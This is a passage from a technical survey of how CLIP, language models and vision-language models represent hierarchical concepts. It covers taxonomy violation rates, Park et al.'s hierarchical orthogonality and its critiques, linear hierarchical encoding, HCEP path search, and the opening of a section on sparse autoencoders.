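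The result doesn't depend on WordNet. On the bird dataset CUB, which has its own taxonomy, trained CLIP had 3.8% violations, compared with 41.2% after shuffling. An untrained encoder had 33.6%, compared with 66.3% after shuffling.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open why photographs have this structure. Averaging hundreds of photographs preserves little besides typical colours and layout, so the structure in the pixels may come more from the scenery than from the animals. Fish, for example, are often photographed in blue water, and land animals are often photographed on grass.

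### Parents are close to their children by construction

The image-side embedding of "dog" is the average of the image embeddings from all dog classes. An average lies near the embeddings that went into it, so a parent will tend to be close to its children even if the taxonomy is meaningless.

Part of the problem is that parent and child share photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed this overlap, random vectors had a violation rate of only 1.2%, lower than that of trained CLIP. They therefore split the photographs of each class into two halves, computed the parents from one half and compared them with concepts computed from the other. The violation rate for random vectors rose to 76%, while the scores for raw pixels and CLIP barely changed. All the figures in the table come from this split.

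But parent and child still share classes after the split. A parent averaged from one half of the labrador and corgi photographs will also resemble the labradors in the other half, because labradors contributed to its average. The shuffled null has to include the same advantage, which requires recomputing every parent after the shuffle. Nguyen and colleagues state only that shuffling preserves the way they average, but they almost certainly did recompute the parents. With shared photographs, random vectors had 1.2% violations under the shuffled taxonomy as well, and the rate couldn't have been so low if each parent had kept its old average after receiving new children.

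A shuffled taxonomy might put labrador, truck and teapot under one parent, but the average of the three is still fairly close to each of them. This is probably why trained CLIP has only 32.9% violations after shuffling, rather than 76%. CLIP separates the classes well, so each one is easy to detect in any average that includes it. Most of the difference between 76% and 3% therefore comes from averaging distinct classes, and the evidence for a hierarchy is the smaller gap between 32.9% and 3.0%. That gap is still large compared with the variation among the five shuffles, which was only about half a point.

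For the same reason, each row has to be compared with its own null. Raw pixels produce 52% as many violations as their null, the untrained encoder 49% and trained CLIP 9%. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged over a parent's immediate children instead of all its images, trained CLIP had a violation rate of 3.9%, against 34.5% for its null. That is about 11% as many, so the weighting of the average makes little difference.

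### Text gets its hierarchy from training

Nguyen and colleagues encoded the name of each concept and found that an untrained text encoder had far more violations than an untrained image encoder at all levels of the taxonomy. After training, the text encoders had few. The pattern was the same when the researchers averaged on the text side too, so it isn't caused by using names for text and averages for images. It also held for smaller and larger versions of CLIP, for SigLIP 2 and for MetaCLIP 2.

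The difference makes sense because two photographs of dogs share colours and shapes, while nothing in the spelling of "labrador" connects it with "dog". A text encoder with random weights would put the two words close together only by chance, so any hierarchy it has after training must come from the image-caption pairs it trained on.

### How captions could pass the hierarchy on

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training in which the image embeddings are fixed and each concept has one text vector that can move freely. Each photograph has one caption, which can be any concept on the path from the root of the taxonomy to the photograph's class.

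Suppose there are 100 photographs of labradors and 100 of corgis. Half of each group have the caption "dog", and the rest have the name of the breed. The text vector for "labrador" then matches 50 images, all of labradors. The vector for "dog" matches 100 images, 50 of each breed.

To find where CLIP's pull on matching pairs and push on mismatches would leave these vectors, Nguyen and colleagues first use a simpler, linear version of the loss, for which they can write down the best text vectors exactly. Up to a positive scale factor, which doesn't affect angles, the vector for concept $k$ is

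$$a_k\;\propto\;\bar z_k-\xi_k\,\bar z,\qquad \xi_k\approx\frac12+\frac{N}{2MN_k}.$$

Here $\bar z_k$ is the average of the $N_k$ images with caption $k$, $\bar z$ is the average of all $N$ images, and $M$ is the number of concepts. $\xi_k$ is about 1 for a concept with an average number of captions and larger for rarer concepts.

In the example, $\bar z_{\text{dog}}$ lies halfway between the labradors and the corgis, as does the image-side embedding of "dog". Each text vector is thus a copy of the corresponding image vector, apart from sampling noise and the subtraction of a multiple of $\bar z$. If these two disturbances are small compared with the lengths of the image vectors, the difference between any two cosines changes by at most a small amount $\tau$. A comparison that holds for the image embeddings by more than $\tau$ therefore also holds for the text embeddings. Call an image comparison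 that holds by $\tau$ or less a near-violation. For every concept, the percentage of text violations is then at most the combined percentage of image violations and near-violations.

The same result holds for the loss that CLIP uses, provided a penalty on long text vectors is strong enough. The subtraction may also explain the modality gap, CLIP's tendency to place image and text embeddings in separate regions of the shared space. The images cluster around their average, and training moves the text vectors away from that average.

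The proof requires several simplifications. It replaces CLIP's rule that all embeddings have length 1 with a penalty on length. The captions for "dog" must cover all breeds evenly, and the average of the breeds must equal the image vector for "dog". The model also has no text encoder, only a separate vector for each concept, so two concepts that never occur in a caption get identical vectors. A real encoder builds its embeddings from words and could sensibly place a name that never appeared in a caption.

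The proof's most serious simplification is holding the image embeddings fixed. The text can then become about as hierarchical as the images, but during real training the images also become more hierarchical, with violations falling from about 28% to 3%. The proof doesn't explain that improvement, and language may be partly responsible for it. In a separate calculation, Nguyen and colleagues updated the images once after the text and found that all images with the same caption then had the same embedding. If something similar happens in CLIP, structure passes from captions to images as well as from images to captions.

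### Does the explanation hold for real embeddings?

The proof gives no guarantee for CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues checked its conditions on three sets of real image embeddings, and none of the sets met them. $\tau$ was above 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines, so every comparison counted as a near-violation. The bound is much too pessimistic because the proof allows for disturbances in any direction. Subtracting multiples of $\bar z$ shifts all the text vectors along a single line, and these shifts mostly cancel when two cosines are compared.

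They then calculated the best text vectors directly, still with the linear loss and fixed images. As a control, they shuffled the more general captions among the photographs, which kept the frequency of each caption but broke its link to the right images. The table gives the violation percentages.

| Fixed image embeddings | Images | Text | Text, shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 25.6 | 27.1 | 61.6 |
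| OpenAI's CLIP | 3.0 | 9.6 | 54.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 2.4 | 8.4 | 54.2 |

Most of the hierarchy carries over to the text, and this depends on which photographs the general captions belong to. However, for the two trained encoders, the text has more than three times as many violations as the images. The first row also shows the effect of the pictures alone. If the images had stayed as they were before training, the text would have ended up with 27% violations.

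Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small CLIP from scratch on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, letting both encoders learn instead of keeping the images fixed. Each caption named one WordNet concept in a standard phrase. In one run the concept could come from any level of the path, in another it was always the most specific class, and in a third they shuffled the general names among the images. The text had the fewest violations when captions came from all levels, from the first pass through the data onward. Violations fell less when captions named only the most specific classes, and stayed high when the general names were shuffled.

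This is the best evidence that mixed captions teach CLIP's text encoder the hierarchy. But text violations also fell somewhat when the captions contained only the most specific names. The simplified model can't explain that, because it would give all the unused general names the same vector. The artificial captions also used names chosen at random from the path, which made "animal" as likely as "labrador" for a given photograph. People who post pictures online probably write "animal" much less often, so the effect may be weaker in CLIP's real training data.

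### Hierarchy from word statistics

A multimodal language model may also get its hierarchy from text, because its language model is trained on a great deal of text before it receives any images. Nava and Wyart (2026) show in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* how a hierarchy can arise only from which words occur near each other.

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together in a text, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their separate frequencies. Nava and Wyart measure association with

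$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

which is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more than chance would predict. They found that the average association falls quickly with the number of steps $d$ between two words in WordNet, roughly as

$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

Each extra step between two concepts in the hierarchy reduces how often they occur together by about 71%. For example, "tree" and "plant" are one step apart and often occur together, while "tree" and "organism" are two steps apart and occur together less often.

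This matters because earlier work showed that word2vec, an older method for giving each word a vector, produces vectors that can be written in terms of the leading eigenvectors of $M$. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the variation among the word vectors lies along that direction.

Nava and Wyart use a taxonomy of seven words, in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". If the association between two words depended only on their distance, as in the formula for $f$, the four largest eigenvalues would be 3.47, 2.71, 1.80 and 1.80. The eigenvector for 3.47 gives all seven words the same sign. The one for 2.71 is positive for the three animal words, negative for the three plant words and zero for "organism". The two for 1.80 separate "bird" from "fish" and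 "flower" from "tree".

Broader divisions produce stronger directions because more words contribute to them. Separating animals from plants uses the associations among three words on each side, while separating bird from fish uses only one word on each side. Nava and Wyart prove that in any regular tree where association is positive and falls with distance, the strongest direction that splits a larger subtree has an eigenvalue at least as high as the strongest one that splits a smaller subtree. This ordering is by strength within one set of vectors, so it doesn't imply that a network processes general concepts first. The same model also produces nearly right angles between the direction for a parent concept and the direction from the parent to its child.

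To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the leading directions of real word vectors with the predicted ones. The match was much better than with shuffled words, both for word2vec and for the output vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The word2vec result mainly confirms that association falls with distance in most parts of WordNet, because they built those vectors from the co-occurrence matrix. Gemma is a better test because it learned by predicting the next word rather than from a co-occurrence matrix. However, the proof doesn't cover that kind of training, and the test left out words with more than one relevant meaning.

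This account applies more to the language model inside a system such as LLaVA than to CLIP, because CLIP's text encoder is not trained to predict neighbouring words.

### From words to pictures

A language model that has learned from text that crows are birds might still fail to recognize a crow in a photograph as a bird. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* by keeping general terms out of a model's training with images.

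Xu and colleagues joined an image encoder, DINOv2, to language models from the Qwen3 family. DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels, so it couldn't have picked up words such as "bird". The researchers froze both networks and trained only the small adapter between them, on yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" The photographs covered 1,216 specific categories, which belonged to 53 general ones. In the strictest version, no training question contained any of the 53 general terms. They then tested the combined model on those terms with new photographs, for example by asking whether a picture of a crow contained a bird.

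They scored the answers by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", where F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The largest model they tested, with 8 billion parameters, scored 78.4 on general terms that had not appeared in its training with images. Guessing at random would score close to 50, so this is a clear improvement of about 28 points over chance. Always giving the more common answer would score only 39.2, but that baseline is too easy to beat because a model that never gives the other answer gets an F1 of zero for it.

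Knowledge of the hierarchy seems to come from the language model's training on text. When Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller language models whose weights were random, the combined system still learned to recognise the specific categories very well, but its answers about general terms were close to chance. Replacing DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, with SigLIP, which was trained with them, made no significant difference. There were only a few training runs for each encoder, so captions may still have a small benefit, but the image encoder evidently doesn't need them.

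One simple explanation is that the adapter translates the photograph into something like the word "crow", and the language model then applies the rule that crows are birds. If so, it shouldn't matter what the pictures of "crows" look like. Xu and colleagues tested this by changing which pictures went with which names. In one version they swapped pictures within a general category, so that "crow" went with photographs of penguins. In another they swapped them across categories, so that "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus. These are the results for the largest model.

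| Training pictures | Macro F1 on unseen general terms |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Exchanged within categories | 79.8 |
| Exchanged across categories | 50.0 |
| Always the more common answer | 39.2 |

Exchanging pictures among birds did not hurt the model's performance, but when pictures of things like kayaks and hummus stood in for birds, the model did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the members of a category must look alike for the language model's knowledge to carry over. They measured this visual coherence as the average cosine similarity between DINOv2's embeddings of the images in a category. The similarity was 0.27 for the real categories and 0.12 after pictures were exchanged across them. In the original experiment, the models also did better on more coherent categories, but how well the language model knew a category from text made no detectable difference.

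The failure with kayaks doesn't prove that the language model has no rule about crows and birds. Systems with a random language model also answered the specific questions well, so the adapter can learn to produce the right "yes" or "no" without making the image tokens resemble words. It may have done the same when the pictures were mixed up, in which case the language model never received anything like "crow" to apply such a rule to.

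Xu and colleagues also exchanged whole categories, so that all the bird names went with pictures of school supplies. This keeps each category coherent but gives it the wrong appearance. If only coherence mattered, the model should still generalise. It scored 51.5, compared with 57.5 for a model trained on the same reduced set with the correct pictures, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Random guessing would again score about 50, so the model with exchanged categories may not have generalised at all, although Xu and colleagues count both scores as above chance because always giving the more common answer would score 34.7. The experiment was small, with 20 specific categories for each general one, and even the correct pictures gave only a weak result. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a category only has to look coherent or also has to look like what its name describes.

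## Are parent and child concepts stored as related directions?

A model might not only place "mammal" near "animal" but also build the vector for "mammal" by adding something to the vector for "animal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what such vectors would look like in text models. Other researchers have since disputed their evidence, extended the search to the inside of the network, and applied the same geometry to CLIP.

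### A child as its parent plus a difference

Park and colleagues study the last step in a language model's prediction of the next word. Each word $y$ in the vocabulary has a vector $\gamma(y)$, and the word's score, or logit, is the dot product of $\gamma(y)$ with the final activation. Adding $k$ to one word's logit multiplies its odds relative to each other word by $e^k$.

Adding a vector for "animal" to the activation should make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. A vector that favoured mammals would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". The "animal" vector therefore needs the same dot product with the vector for every animal word.

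Dot products and angles depend on how one scales the space, and the vocabulary vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Park and colleagues first remove these differences by whitening:

$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y)-\mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big).$$

Whitening subtracts the average word vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. They apply the opposite rescaling to the activations, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In earlier work, they argued that concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, should be at right angles when the space is scaled correctly. Whitening is their estimate of that scaling.

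If $Y(w)$ is the set of words that belong to concept $w$, an ideal concept vector $\ell_w$ satisfies

$$\ell_w^\top g(y)=\begin{cases}\|\ell_w\|^2 & \text{if } y\in Y(w),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Park and colleagues prove that, for a parent $w$ and its child $z$, such vectors must also satisfy

$$\ell_w^\top(\ell_z-\ell_w)=0.$$

A child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a difference perpendicular to it, a property called hierarchical orthogonality. The parent's vector is also perpendicular to the difference between any two of its children's vectors, and the difference added at each further level of the hierarchy is perpendicular to the one added at the level before.

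In a small example, the concept vectors are (2, 0, 0) for "animal", (2, 1, 0) for "mammal" and (2, 0, 1) for "bird". The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal". The table lists three words that fit these concept vectors and how much each word's logit changes when a vector is added to the activation.

| Word | Word vector | Add "animal" | Add "mammal" minus "animal" |
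|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, −4) | +4 | +1 |
| crow | (2, −4, 1) | +4 | −4 |
| truck | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Adding "animal" multiplies the odds of "dog" against "truck" by $e^4$, or about 55, but doesn't change the odds of "dog" against "crow". Adding the difference multiplies the odds of "dog" against "crow" by $e^5$, or about 148. The difference therefore means something like "a mammal and not another kind of animal".

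The concept vectors themselves point in similar directions rather than at right angles. "Animal" and "mammal" have a cosine similarity of 0.89, and the siblings "mammal" and "bird" have a similarity of 0.80 because both of their vectors include the whole "animal" vector. A child's vector is also always longer than its parent's (here 2.24 against 2), so in this geometry the shorter of the two belongs to the more general concept.

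Park and colleagues also predict that sibling concepts form a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners. Two siblings form a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. They argue that a model should be able to make "fish" more likely without changing the odds of "mammal" against "bird", which it couldn't do if the three vectors lay on one line.

### Measuring the vectors in Gemma and LLaMA-3

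To test these predictions, Park and colleagues took the words for each concept from WordNet. For "mammal", for example, they used every word listed anywhere below it, plus plurals and capitalised forms. They kept concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 entries, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers.

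They estimated each concept vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the concept's words all have nearly the same value, well away from the rest of the vocabulary:

$$\tilde g_w=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]}{\|\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]\|},\qquad \ell_w=\big(\tilde g_w^\top\mathbb{E}[g_w]\big)\,\tilde g_w.$$

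Here $g_w$ is the vector of a random word from $Y(w)$, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when there are fewer words than dimensions. Simply averaging the word vectors also works, but the words then scatter more widely around their expected value.

In the main test, they estimated each vector from 70% of the concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words' scores fell to about 0.

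The cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to 0, as predicted. It was not close to 0 without whitening, so the two are nearly orthogonal only in the rescaled space. The results for LLaMA-3 8B were similar.

The researchers also calculated how adding a parent direction would change the model's predictions. The direction from "plant" to "animal", scaled to length 1, raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06 on average, although the standard deviation was 1.2, so individual pairs did shift. This is a limited test of the model's behaviour, because the change in a word's logit is the dot product of the concept vector and that word's vector, whatever the text, and the researchers had estimated the concept vectors from those same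 words.

### The same shapes from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, published on the blog track of the same 2025 conference, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the right angles and simplices provide no evidence about meaning. They ran Park's code on five made-up categories of about 100 unrelated words each and got the same right angles and simplices. They also got both for animals after replacing Gemma's vocabulary vectors with random, untrained ones.

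They also tested emotions, expecting joy words to have negative values along the sadness direction because "joy" and "sadness" are opposites, but the values clustered around zero. They argue that a geometry in which opposites look unrelated is a poor basis for steering, since moving away from sadness wouldn't move the model towards joy.

The large number of dimensions explains much of this. The cosine between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions that is 0.02, so almost any two random directions are nearly orthogonal. Whitening also brings real word vectors closer to orthogonal by removing the directions they share. It could make them all exactly orthogonal if there were no more words than dimensions, but Gemma has 125 times as many words as dimensions, so the effect is only approximate.

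The result also depends on the child's words being among the parent's words. If the parent and child vectors were at right angles and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) would be −0.71, not 0. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a meaningless parent containing "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", and a child containing only the first three. Suppose the six word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and each concept is the average of its words. The parent then has a dot product of 1/6 with each word, and therefore 1/6 with both the child and itself. Its dot product with the difference is therefore exactly 0, and any other list and any part of it would likewise pass the test.

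The simplices are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Either alignment almost never occurs by chance in 2,048 dimensions.

### What survives of the original claims

An early version of the objection appeared online as *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. A member of Park's team replied in the comments, conceding that the first experiments lacked baselines and pointing to new ones. The commenter also objected that the plot for emotions never used a vector for "joy". When "joy" and "sadness" each had a vector, the cosine between them was 0.22.

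The reply is convincing for emotions. Under the theory, words outside a concept should have a value of zero along its direction, so joy words should have a value of zero along the "sadness" direction. Siblings should also be somewhat similar because they share a parent, here "emotion", so a small positive cosine between them is consistent with the theory. Steering is still a concern, because a direction that removes sadness without adding joy may not be the one a user wants.

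The nonsense categories are a more serious problem, and the new baselines only partly solve it. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, parent and difference were still at right angles, as the six-word example predicts. They then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words, so that the child's word list was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosine between parent and difference stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

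Sampling alone would produce roughly that −0.2. The parent's average includes only about 70% of the words in the child's sample, so it overlaps less with the child's average than with itself. For plain averages of orthogonal words, the expected cosine is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. The real vectors avoid this because animal words have something in common, so any large sample of them gives nearly the same vector. The split test therefore mostly reproduces the earlier finding that a concept's direction carries over to held-out words.

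That finding may be overstated. The lists contain variants such as "dog", "dogs" and "Dog", and if the split treats these as separate words, some held-out words are near-copies of training words. Shuffling breaks up the variants as well as the categories, so the shuffled baseline can't rule out that these near-copies inflate the result.

The best evidence is that siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors in Gemma, as do other concepts that are close in WordNet. After shuffling, parents still resembled their children because they shared words, but siblings became nearly orthogonal. Neither the overlap between word lists nor the spelling variants can explain the similarity between siblings. Golechha and colleagues are right that the simplices are no evidence and that right angles alone are very weak evidence, but "trivially true" is too strong a description of the results as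 a whole, because related concepts in Gemma's vocabulary do share a component. They may share it only because related words occur together in text, which is how Nava and Wyart explain the same geometry.

### Inside the network

The whitening step uses the vocabulary vectors, so it applies only to the final layer and only to concepts whose names are single vocabulary entries. Earlier layers are harder to describe with one vector per concept. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* that a change of context moves different concepts in different directions and by different amounts.

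Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, look instead for a rule that maps a child's activation to its parent's. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, handles names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They use hierarchies from five domains, including one that runs from Cairo to Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa. Some, like this one, are part-whole hierarchies, since Cairo is part of Egypt, not a kind of Egypt.

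For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", the method takes the activation $s$ at the last token of the child's name and approximates the parent's activation at a later layer by

$$R(s)=Ws+b.$$

The matrix $W$ is the average rate at which the later activation changes with small changes in $s$, and $b$ is a constant vector. Each domain and each step of the hierarchy has its own $W$ and $b$. Running the rule backwards with an approximate inverse of $W$ turns the parent's activation into a direction among the children's activations, such as "part of Japan".

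Sakata and colleagues tested these directions in two ways. To measure accuracy, they predicted each child's parent by picking the parent direction with the highest dot product with the child's activation. To measure causal effect, they subtracted one parent's direction from the activation and added another's. They replaced "part of France" with "part of Germany" at the word "Paris", then checked whether the model gave Germany a higher probability than France. They used only relations the model already got right, and they trained and tested on separate branches. For instance, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

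The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B in percent, averaged over the steps of each hierarchy. "Average" uses the mean activation of a parent's children as its direction, and SVM is a standard linear classifier.

| Domain | Accuracy: average | Accuracy: SVM | Accuracy: new method | Causal: average | Causal: SVM | Causal: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41 | 55 | 68 | 42 | 58 | 67 |
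| Research topics | 29 | 36 | 52 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| People | 47 | 63 | 89 | 10 | 32 | 65 |
| Organisations | 35 | 72 | 93 | 7 | 35 | 57 |
| Organisms | 44 | 55 | 72 | 18 | 28 | 57 |

The new method did best throughout, even though the SVM was trained on some of the test data because it can't otherwise predict parents outside the training branches. The "average" directions are often much better at identifying the parent than at changing the answer (47% versus 10% for people).

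Results varied between models. On examples that all four tested models knew, Qwen3 14B had accuracies between 58% and 90%, but its causal scores for research topics and organisms were only 12%. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not store the relevant information linearly.

Predictions at different steps can also be inconsistent. For Leping, a city in China, the method predicted India as the country but Eastern Asia as the region. It correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans and then put them under fish.

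Scores peaked when the approximate inverse of $W$ had a rank of about 150 to 250, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. Rules trained on one domain often identified parents in another, but their causal effect was much weaker there. The models seem to use different directions for the hierarchy of places and that of people.

Sakata and colleagues mainly conclude that the different domains still have the same overall shape. They measured the shape of each cloud of concept vectors with persistent homology, which tracks clusters and holes as one connects points at increasing distances. The average distance between the shapes of two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary text such as film reviews. This comparison isn't fair, because the hierarchical vectors had been put through the inverse map and averaged over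 examples, while the vectors for ordinary text were unprocessed activations of nouns. The processing could have made the domains look alike. Vectors from a shuffled hierarchy, processed in the same way, would be a better baseline.

These results show that several models encode parent relations in a form that is easy to read and often possible to change. But a linear rule could map "Osaka" to "Japan" even if the child's activation were not the parent's plus an orthogonal difference, so the results don't establish that geometry.

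### Fitting a taxonomy to CLIP

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* applies Park's geometry to image-text encoders. Its method, HCEP, takes a taxonomy as input and explains an image by a path through it, such as animal, mammal, cat.

Each class embedding is the average of the CLIP embeddings of its images, and each parent is the average of its children. HCEP then builds a dictionary from the differences between children and parents. A labrador's embedding is the sum of the differences along its path:

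$$a_{\text{labrador}}=a_{\text{animal}}+(a_{\text{mammal}}-a_{\text{animal}})+(a_{\text{dog}}-a_{\text{mammal}})+(a_{\text{labrador}}-a_{\text{dog}}).$$

The dictionary contains differences between concept vectors because the shortest explanation of a labrador would otherwise be just "labrador", which is uninformative. Park and colleagues had recommended differences for a related reason: the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" point in such similar directions that they are hard to tell apart.

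Ideally, every concept's descendants lie inside a cone around it, and the cones of siblings don't overlap. If each concept has $b$ children, it is enough for the cones to shrink at each level to less than half their width and to no more than $1/b$ of it. With three children per concept, the half-widths could be 60°, 20° and 6.7°. HCEP's ideal also includes Park's right angles and a simplex of siblings, this time a regular one with equal sides, which random points would not form exactly. A hierarchy with $L$ levels then needs at least

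$$d\ge L+b-1$$

dimensions, because every ancestor uses up one dimension and the $b$ siblings need $b-1$. WordNet's noun hierarchy for ImageNet has 14 levels and up to 25 children per concept, which requires 38 dimensions. CLIP has 768.

In CLIP's ImageNet embeddings, most branches were tightly clustered and well separated. The cosine between parents and differences was close to 0, while randomly paired concepts gave other values. But this second result follows largely from the averaging. If a parent is the average of its children, the differences add up to zero, so their dot products with the parent also add up to zero, whatever the children are. For two children, the dot product is

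$$(c_1-p)^\top p=\frac{\|c_1\|^2-\|c_2\|^2}{4},\qquad p=\frac{c_1+c_2}{2}.$$

If a parent's vector is the average of its two children's vectors, its dot product with the difference between them is exactly 0 whenever the children's vectors are equally long, even if one child is a Labrador and the other a truck. Random pairs lack this built-in relation, so they aren't a suitable control. The right control would shuffle the taxonomy and recompute each parent from its new children.

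### Searching for a path

To explain a new image, HCEP looks for a small set of dictionary entries that add up to the image's embedding. The standard algorithm for such problems is orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Start with the whole image embedding as the unexplained part.
2. Choose the entry with the highest absolute cosine similarity to the unexplained part.
3. Recalculate the weights of all chosen entries to fit the image as closely as possible.
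4. Subtract the result from the image, and repeat with what remains.

This algorithm does not use the taxonomy, so its explanation of an image can jump from one branch to another. For example, after it subtracts "animal", "bear" and the entries between them from a photograph of a polar bear, most of what remains may represent white fur. The entry that turns "wolf" into "white wolf" could then match the remainder better than the entry that turns "bear" into "polar bear".

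HCEP prevents such jumps by considering only the children of the last concept chosen. It also keeps several paths at once and, after each step, discards those that leave the most unexplained. It can therefore recover from a wrong choice near the root, unlike the single walk down Schwalbe and colleagues' trees.

A theorem about matching pursuit explains why fewer candidates help. Let $\hat D_S$ contain the correct entries, scaled to length 1, and let $\hat d_j$ be an incorrect one. In the absence of noise, the algorithm is certain to find the correct entries if

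$$\max_{j\notin S}\|\hat D_S^{\dagger}\hat d_j\|_1<1.$$

To check the guarantee, one approximates each incorrect entry by a combination of correct ones and adds up the absolute weights. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.7 for one incorrect entry and 0.3 and 0.4 for another, the sums are 1.3 and 0.7, and the first entry voids the guarantee. If HCEP never considers the branch containing that entry, only the second entry counts and the guarantee holds. Removing candidates cannot raise the largest sum, so the hierarchical search has a guarantee in more cases, provided it hasn't already discarded the correct branch.

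The researchers first compared the two algorithms on artificial data with 2,187 classes in a seven-level tree. The hierarchical search recovered more of the correct path and included fewer wrong entries. The test favoured the hierarchical search because they had generated the data from HCEP's own geometry.

They found the same advantage on ImageNet, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100, for which a language model wrote the taxonomy. The method classified images about as accurately as other interpretable methods, and more accurately when each class had only a few training images. SigLIP embeddings gave similar results to CLIP's.

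Some of HCEP's advantage over ordinary matching pursuit is automatic, because the score is higher for valid paths and only HCEP's hierarchical search must return one. Its advantage over a simpler method that always moves to the nearest child is more informative, because that method also returns valid paths. Part of this second gain probably comes from keeping several paths, since precision rose when the researchers increased the number of paths kept from 1 to 32.

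HCEP takes a tree supplied by people or a language model and finds the path in it that best fits an image, so it does not discover a hierarchy in CLIP. Even a poor tree might score well, because the differences along any path to a class add up to that class's embedding. If labrador's parent were "kitchenware", the algorithm could still reach labrador, and the score would count "kitchenware" as a correct part of the explanation. Running the same search on shuffled trees would show how much the results depend on WordNet's arrangement.

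## How do sparse autoencoders recover concepts at several levels?

Unlike HCEP, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a taxonomy. It learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, and researchers then look for general and specific concepts among them. In the basic design, training can make a general feature inactive when a more specific one applies, which makes hierarchies harder to recover. Several newer designs try to prevent this or work around it.

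### The basic design

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation of $x$. In the common top-k version,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat x=b+W_{\text{dec}}\,z=b+\sum_j z_j w_j.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any that are negative. The columns $w_j$ of the decoder matrix are the dictionary's directions, so the approximation is a constant vector $b$ plus a weighted sum of at most $k$ directions. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ to reduce the reconstruction error,

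$$\mathcal L(x)=\|x-\hat x\|^2.$$

The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, used between 6,144 and 24,576 features for CLIP embeddings of 768 numbers.

An older version replaces the top-k step with a penalty $\lambda\sum_j z_j$ added to the loss. The penalty keeps most features at zero but also weakens the rest. If an activation has a true strength $s$ along a direction of length 1, the value of $z$ that minimises $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$ is $s-\lambda/2$, which is too low by $\lambda/2$.

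The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder measures how well it reconstructs activations, without any reference to concepts. Researchers hope that if a dictionary can rebuild any activation from a few entries, people will be able to name its entries.

### Why "dog" can fall silent on a labrador

Suppose every dog has an activation of 1 along a "dog" direction, and labradors also have an activation of 1 along a perpendicular direction. Labradors are then at (1, 1) and other dogs at (1, 0). This matches the geometry of Park and colleagues, where a child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a difference.

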